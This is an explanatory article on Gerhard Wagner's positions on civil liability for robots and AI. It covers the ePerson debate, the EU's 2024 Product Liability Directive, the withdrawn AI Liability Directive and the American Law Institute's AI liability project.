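Wagner treats legal personality as a practical tool. A company can own property and owe debts although it has no mind, so he does not ask whether a robot is intelligent enough to be a person. Klaus Staudacher and the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin argue on different grounds in *Philosophical Reflections on AI Responsibility*. They reject the ePerson because responsibility requires a degree of reason, freedom and autonomy that machines will lack for the foreseeable future. Christiane Wendehorst (2020), a private law scholar in Vienna, also opposes recognizing ePersons.

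Wagner's decisive objection to making robots themselves liable is that a robot with no assets cannot compensate anybody. If the robot alone is liable, its manufacturer and user are protected, as shareholders are by a company, and they shift the cost of the accident onto the victim. The threat of damages would not make the robot more careful either. Wagner told the Ethics Council that whether an algorithm learns depends on its code, and that money has no influence on it. On his slide about direct liability for robots, he wrote "Lieber nicht!" ("Better not!").

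Supporters of the ePerson propose giving each robot a fund. Wagner considers compulsory insurance more efficient because it does not tie up capital that may never be needed. But if the policy covers €1 million and an accident causes €3 million of harm, the victim loses €2 million while the manufacturer and user owe nothing. Wagner says there may be good reasons to cap liability, but lawmakers should debate a cap openly rather than hide it inside a new legal status.

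His one concession concerns unbundled products, devices that the user can modify or whose hardware and software come from different suppliers. Suppose someone buys a robot arm from one company, installs another company's program and changes the speed limit. If the arm then breaks a visitor's wrist, each of the three can blame the others, and the visitor has little chance of finding out who is right. Because all three had some control over the robot, there is no obvious cheapest cost avoider. An insured ePerson would give the visitor a single party to claim against. Its insurer would pay and would then have to prove which of the three was responsible.

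Wagner therefore advised policymakers in 2018 to concentrate on product liability until unbundled products became common. This advice is consistent with his 2017 view that courts could adapt the existing rules and that lawmakers had no reason to shift the balance towards manufacturers. But it leaves the first victims of unbundled robots in a difficult position, because they would have to sue before any reform.

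### Teubner's limited status

Gunther Teubner, a legal theorist in Frankfurt, made the most developed German case for giving software some legal status in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?*, published in the *Archiv* in 2018. He proposes a partial legal capacity suited to what the software does, and does not want robots to be full legal persons with their own money. For example, a program that negotiates contracts could act as a representative, and one that performs a task could count as an assistant, with the person or firm using it liable for its wrongful decisions.

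Teubner wants to close a gap in fault-based liability. If a program makes a harmful decision that neither its maker nor its user could have foreseen, no human has been careless, and the victim receives nothing. Under Teubner's rule the user pays, just as an employer who was not careless may have to pay for an employee's mistake. If nobody can identify which program in a network was at fault, he would have the participants share the loss through a common pool.

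Wagner's main objection to the ePerson has little force here, because a person or firm with assets remains liable. He came close to Teubner's result himself when he told the Ethics Council that courts could conceivably apply the rules on human assistants to a care robot by analogy. A nursing service would then be liable under its contract for the robot's misconduct, even if its own staff had done everything right. He did not think this required a new legal status.

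Wagner and Teubner differ more over whom the law should hold responsible. Teubner would hold the party that uses the software and benefits from delegating work to it responsible, while Wagner focuses on the manufacturer because it can improve the software. A nursing service, for example, can train its staff and supervise a robot, but it cannot rewrite the robot's program. Teubner's rule also requires a court to decide when a program has acted wrongly, so the court must still choose between human and machine standards.

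### Borghetti's doubts about defect

Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, a private law scholar in Paris, spoke directly after Wagner in Münster. He asked whether defectiveness is an appropriate notion for damage involving AI, and largely answered no. In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and the Internet of Things*, he considers comparing an algorithm with a reasonable human being, comparing it with another algorithm in the same situation, and comparing overall results. He then discusses autonomous vehicles, medical robots and household robots separately.

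Wagner agrees with much of the diagnosis. He rejects the human standard, and his own analysis shows how badly ranking fleets can work. But he kept the manufacturer's liability for defects at the centre, and told the Ethics Council in 2019 that the manufacturer was the key figure in preventing harm.

The disagreement has limited consequences for cars, because the keeper's insurer compensates the victim whether or not anyone can define a defect. A patient dropped by a care robot has no such insurer. Unless the nursing service was careless or a court treats the robot as its assistant, the patient has to prove a defect under a test that Wagner considered hard for judges to apply.

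## How has Wagner responded to the EU's new liability rules?

Wagner has judged the EU's proposals by the principle that liability should follow control over the risk. He had used this principle in his work on robots, and he relied on it again in a 2020 article on responsibility and digital technology in the insurance law journal *Versicherungsrecht*. In *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, Wagner (2025) still cites the 2020 article for this principle.

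### The Parliament's plan for operators

The European Parliament took a different approach on 20 October 2020, proposing a regulation on AI liability that focused on operators. The operator of a high-risk system, such as an autonomous vehicle, would have been strictly liable for harm the system caused. Wagner explains in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022) that the basic idea was to modify Germany's liability rules for cars and extend them to all high-risk AI.

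The draft covered two kinds of operator. A hospital using a surgical robot, for example, would be the "frontend" operator, because it controls the robot's use and benefits from it. A company that keeps supplying the robot with data and digital services would be the "backend" operator. This would usually be the manufacturer, so the draft overlapped with product liability. The draft gave the 1985 directive priority for manufacturers, but lawyers disagreed about whether that barred claims under the new regulation or only meant that courts should apply the directive first.

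Wagner criticised the plan in a chapter of *Law by Algorithm* in 2021 and again a year later. He compares the user of an autonomous car to a bus passenger, who does not steer and should not pay for a crash. In his view, people who cannot prevent an accident by taking more care should not be strictly liable for it. They could still reduce accidents by using the machine less, but he thinks the manufacturer can influence how much they use it through the price. If a car causes an average of two cents of harm per kilometre, a manufacturer that has to pay for it can charge two cents more per kilometre.

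This works only if customers pay by use, which is why Wagner earlier proposed car sharing. The bus comparison also counts against the strict liability of car keepers, which he would retain, because keepers do not steer an autonomous car either.

### Wendehorst and other supporters of strict liability

Operator liability had serious academic backing. In 2019 an expert group that included Christiane Wendehorst advised the European Commission to adopt it for digital technology that operates outside private settings and can typically cause significant harm. The group defined the operator as the person who controls the risk and who benefits from the operation. If a frontend and a backend operator shared control, the one with more control would be liable.

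The group and Wagner are closer on control than the terms "operator" and "manufacturer" suggest, since a manufacturer that constantly updates its cars could well be the operator with more control. They disagree about whether liability should depend on a defect. If a delivery robot knocks over a pedestrian, the group's rule makes the operator pay even if the robot had no defect. Under product liability, the pedestrian recovers only if the robot was defective, and must otherwise find a person who was careless.

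Zech (2020), whose view of robots as inherently defective Wagner had rejected, supports strict liability because he thinks it can be a sensible way to steer technologies about which so little is known, including how to explain what a learning system does. Strict liability gives a firm a reason to find out which safer designs are available, because the firm pays for all the harm it causes. Under a defect test, the court has to find this out.

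Ann-Kristin Mayrhofer, in *Product Liability in the Age of AI*, also sees significant limits in the defect-based approach and would add truly strict liability for particularly dangerous products. Her proposal is harder for Wagner to answer than the Parliament's plan because it does not depend on shifting liability to users, and because he had considered strict liability for manufacturers himself when he saw how hard it would be to prove a defect in a learning system.

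### The Commission's two proposals

On 28 September 2022 the Commission proposed a complete revision of the product liability directive and an AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law. Wagner (2024) reports in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* that the Commission's justice and internal market departments had argued over what to do before the Commission decided to update manufacturers' liability.

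Wagner welcomed the decision "emphatically and without reservations". He called the first proposal "a great leap forward" that could become a worldwide benchmark. In 2023 he published a German article on each proposal in the *JuristenZeitung*.

He doubted from the start that the EU needed the second directive. It contained only rules on access to evidence and on when courts should presume fault or causation, not grounds of liability. It also mainly targeted the "providers" of AI systems, the same companies that product liability law calls manufacturers.

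In 2024 Wagner identified a possible role for the proposed AI Liability Directive in covering harms that product liability leaves out, such as violations of privacy or dignity and purely financial loss. A job applicant rejected by biased software, for example, has suffered no injury to body or property and needs another basis for a claim. Wagner agrees that product liability should not cover these harms. In privacy cases, for instance, a court has to weigh privacy against free speech, and it cannot do that by asking whether a product is defective.

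By February 2025 he saw no good reason for the second directive. Germany's equal treatment statute already provides compensation for discrimination, whether or not AI is involved, and he would leave privacy and dignity to national law. These points cover two of the three uses he had identified for the directive, but not the third, purely financial loss. Later that month the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it withdrew it before the end of the year.

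The revised product liability directive passed quickly. Negotiators agreed on it at the end of 2023, and it appeared in the Official Journal as Directive (EU) 2024/2853 in November 2024. Wagner found it a mystery that industry did not visibly resist, even though it lost a possible cap on liability that it had fought hard for before 1985. One explanation he offers is that the flood of claims industry had feared never came. Another is that most consumer goods apart from cars now come from outside the EU, so European manufacturers had less to defend.

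### Software, information and services

Under the new directive, software is a product whether it comes on a disc, as a download or by subscription. This includes programs written for a single customer, and Recital 13 lists AI systems as an example of software. Wagner had never been convinced by the old argument that a program was a product because it came on a disc. The European Court of Justice undermined that argument in 2021, when it held in a case about wrong health advice in a newspaper that printing information on paper does not make it a product.

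Wagner thinks that judgment still keeps an app that gives wrong information about edible mushrooms outside product liability, because the fault lies in the information. He also expects far-reaching consequences for large language models such as ChatGPT. These two views are hard to apply together. If a chatbot tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe, the answer is information, but a flaw in the software may have produced it. A court would have to decide whether the information or the flaw caused the poisoning.

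The directive exempts open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a package containing such software is liable for the whole package, including the parts volunteers wrote. Wagner considers the exemption largely pointless, since product liability applies only to commercial suppliers anyway and volunteers remain subject to national tort law.

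Services are covered only if a product needs them to perform one of its functions and they affect its safety. For instance, if a car's navigation system shows the wrong speed limit and this causes an accident, the carmaker may be liable. The company that supplied the faulty data may also be liable, provided it agreed to the connection with the car. If the owner connects an outside service without the carmaker's consent, the carmaker is not responsible for that service. Wagner sees this as another application of his control principle.

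### Updates and the meaning of defect

Under the new directive, if the manufacturer keeps control of a product after the sale, the test for a defect applies at the moment that control ends, no longer on the day the product reached the market. Suppose a company sells a robot lawnmower in 2027, learns in 2028 that its software sometimes fails to recognise children, and sends no update. If the mower injures a child in 2029, the company cannot defend itself by proving that the mower met the standards of 2027.

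According to a recital added during the negotiations, the directive does not oblige manufacturers to provide updates. Wagner calls this a mystery, because a company that has to pay damages for a missing update in effect has a duty to provide it. Owners cannot use the directive to demand the update, though; they need a contract for that, usually with the seller. Unlike product safety law, the directive also does not require manufacturers to monitor their products in use or recall them, but a recall ordered by an authority counts as evidence on whether the product was defective.

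The recitals describe these rules as liability without fault. As with the 1985 directive, Wagner thinks this description fits manufacturing flaws but not design defects. He also accepts it for importers and dealers, who are liable even if they could not have noticed the defect. The new text still refers to the safety the public is entitled to expect, which Wagner still reads as calling for the risk-utility test. French courts have refused to weigh a drug's risks against its benefits, so the same wording may lead to different results across the EU.

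The directive also lists a product's ability to keep learning among the factors courts should consider. It does not explain how to compare one learning system with another, the problem that made Wagner doubt the fleet test.

A product can now also be defective because it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Wagner warns against reading this too broadly. A diesel car that breaks emissions rules is no more likely to crash, so the violation should not make its manufacturer liable for a crash. He also does not think that complying with safety rules should automatically protect a manufacturer from liability. He regards the requirements of the EU's AI Act as too soft to determine whether a product is safe.

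### Proving the claim

The new rules on evidence could matter as much in practice as the wider definition of a product. Claimants who present enough facts to make their claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

Courts must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The second condition fits Wagner's view of the diesel example, because emissions rules are not meant to prevent crashes. Courts must presume causation if the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

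A further rule helps with complex technology. If proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, claimants need only show that a defect, its causal role, or both are likely. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. This improves the position of the patient dropped by a care robot, but the court still has to know what would count as a defect. Wagner stressed the practical importance of these rules in 2024 but left their analysis to Zoé Jacquemin, another contributor to the same journal issue.

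### Importers, warehouses and platforms

Many products reach European buyers directly from manufacturers abroad, whom an injured person can hardly sue. If someone in Berlin orders a vacuum cleaner from China and it sets fire to the flat, the directive provides several possible defendants in the EU. The first are the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative, if any. If there is neither, a fulfilment service provider is liable, meaning a company that does at least two of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the goods. A dealer has to pay only if it fails to name a liable party or its own supplier within a month.

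An online marketplace that merely connects buyers and sellers is in the same position as a dealer only if an average consumer would think the platform itself was selling the product. A Californian court went further in *Loomis v. Amazon.com* and held Amazon liable for goods that other companies sold on its marketplace. Wagner admires the simplicity of this solution but doubts that a marketplace is the cheapest cost avoider for goods it never handles. He adds that customers who knowingly buy from a seller abroad cannot reasonably expect the law to give them someone to sue at home. This argument is less persuasive when a product starts a fire that spreads to a neighbour's flat, since the neighbour chose neither the seller nor the platform.

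Wagner also questions whether authorised representatives, who often act for many foreign manufacturers, can afford to pay. He suggests that Germany require them to carry liability insurance, perhaps for €85 million, the amount of the old German cap.

Wagner had already written about platforms in "Taming the giants", a 2021 article with Martin Eifert, Axel Metzger and Heike Schweitzer. It covers the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms as gatekeepers, and the Digital Services Act, which sets out platforms' responsibilities for content. The Digital Services Act largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and Wagner finds that the new product liability directive leaves this protection in place. Wagner (2022), an article that grew out of a talk in Freiburg in September 2020, discusses platforms and autonomous systems together as questions of liability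 in digital markets.

### Wagner's criticisms

Wagner's main complaint is that the directive still treats product liability as consumer protection. Anyone can claim for an injury, but damage to property is excluded if the owner uses it only for work. He gives the example of two cars that collide while trying to avoid a defective bicycle. If each car suffers €10,000 of damage and one is used solely for business, the bicycle manufacturer owes only €10,000 under the directive, although the defect caused €20,000 of damage. The owner of the business car has to rely on national law.

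He traces this to the origins of the 1985 directive. Hans-Claudius Taschner, the Commission official responsible for it, saw product liability as a kind of insurance, with manufacturers paying victims and spreading the cost across their prices. Wagner is concerned with the manufacturer's incentive to make safe products, which should not depend on whose property is damaged. He also points out that the case establishing manufacturers' liability in German tort law involved damage to a business.

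The new protection for data is also limited to data that people do not use for work, and Wagner expects it to have almost no practical effect. If someone loses wedding photos but has a backup, there is hardly any loss. Without a backup, the loss is mainly emotional, and the directive leaves compensation for that to national law.

The directive also stops requiring claimants to bear €500 of property damage themselves and stops allowing member states to cap total liability. Wagner approves of both changes. Claims still expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Wagner would have preferred no final deadline for such injuries, because some diseases take more than 25 years to develop.

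On the whole, Wagner prefers the directive to the AI Act. Lawmakers cannot yet specify what makes an AI system safe, so he expects the act's general duties to produce a lot of documentation and doubts they will prevent much harm. As with supply chains, he would rather leave the details to courts, which decide after something has gone wrong.

Wagner questions whether the EU needed to legislate, since the European Court of Justice could have reached many of the same results by interpreting the 1985 directive. But he also notes that after almost four decades the court had not yet clarified the concept of a defect, so companies and injured people might have waited a long time for answers. He concluded that once the EU had decided to act, the new directive was "the best one could hope for".

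The table compares positions Wagner had taken before the final text with the outcome.

| Wagner's earlier position | Result in the 2024 directive |
|---|---|
| Software is a product even without a disc | Adopted |
| Manufacturers should offer safety updates to existing owners | Liability for harm from missing updates, but no right to the update itself |
| No new strict liability for users of AI | Users remain under national law |
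| Costs and benefits decide whether a design is defective | Public expectations remain in the text, which Wagner reads as allowing the comparison |
| Business property should have the same protection | Covered only if the owner also uses it privately |

The overlap does not show that Wagner influenced the law. He writes that the tight schedule left little or no time for academic input, and other scholars, including a group at the European Law Institute, were also commenting on the proposal.

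### The position in December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Products sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, so courts will have to apply both sets of rules for some years. In December 2025, the German cabinet approved a bill to modernise the country's Product Liability Act.

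At the beginning of that year, Wagner had advised German lawmakers to make clear that a "developer" means someone who develops software, so that an engineering firm advising a manufacturer does not become liable as a manufacturer. He also advised them to stop the ten-year period from running while the parties negotiate a settlement, as German law already does for ordinary limitation periods. In 2024 he had urged all member states to extend the new rules to business property. France had done the same under the old directive, and the European Court of Justice allowed it.

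### The American Law Institute's project

Wagner defends a scope for European product liability close to that of an American Law Institute project on civil liability for AI. The institute is a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars whose texts on US law often guide the courts. Its council approved the project in October 2024. According to the institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the project covers bodily injury and property damage. The institute is dealing with copyright, defamation and privacy, which raise separate legal questions, in other projects.

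Mark Geistfeld, whose work on autonomous cars Wagner had relied on since 2017, leads the project. He said at the launch that there were too few court decisions for a restatement, the institute's usual summary of existing case law. The project will instead produce principles that courts and lawmakers can use while the law is still developing. The difficult questions he listed included opaque decisions, long supply chains, open-source code and systems that can serve almost any purpose. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* names Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale as the second reporter, the institute's term for a scholar who drafts its texts.

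The American Law Institute's project page for *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Wagner, who joined in 2025, without stating his role. His name appears in the alphabetical group after the two reporters, so he is probably an adviser, who comments on drafts. The same group includes Wendehorst, lawyers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Catherine Sharkey, a New York scholar who welcomed the Amazon decision that Wagner criticises. Borghetti's name appears further down. Only members and participants can read the drafts.

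Opinions differ widely in the scholarship that The ALI Adviser presents alongside the project. One article defends negligence as the main basis of liability for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. Another argues that strict liability for companies that distribute AI commercially would make compensating victims through insurance much more expensive. A third proposes reviving the test of what consumers expect when a product malfunctions, although Wagner considers consumer expectations an empty standard.
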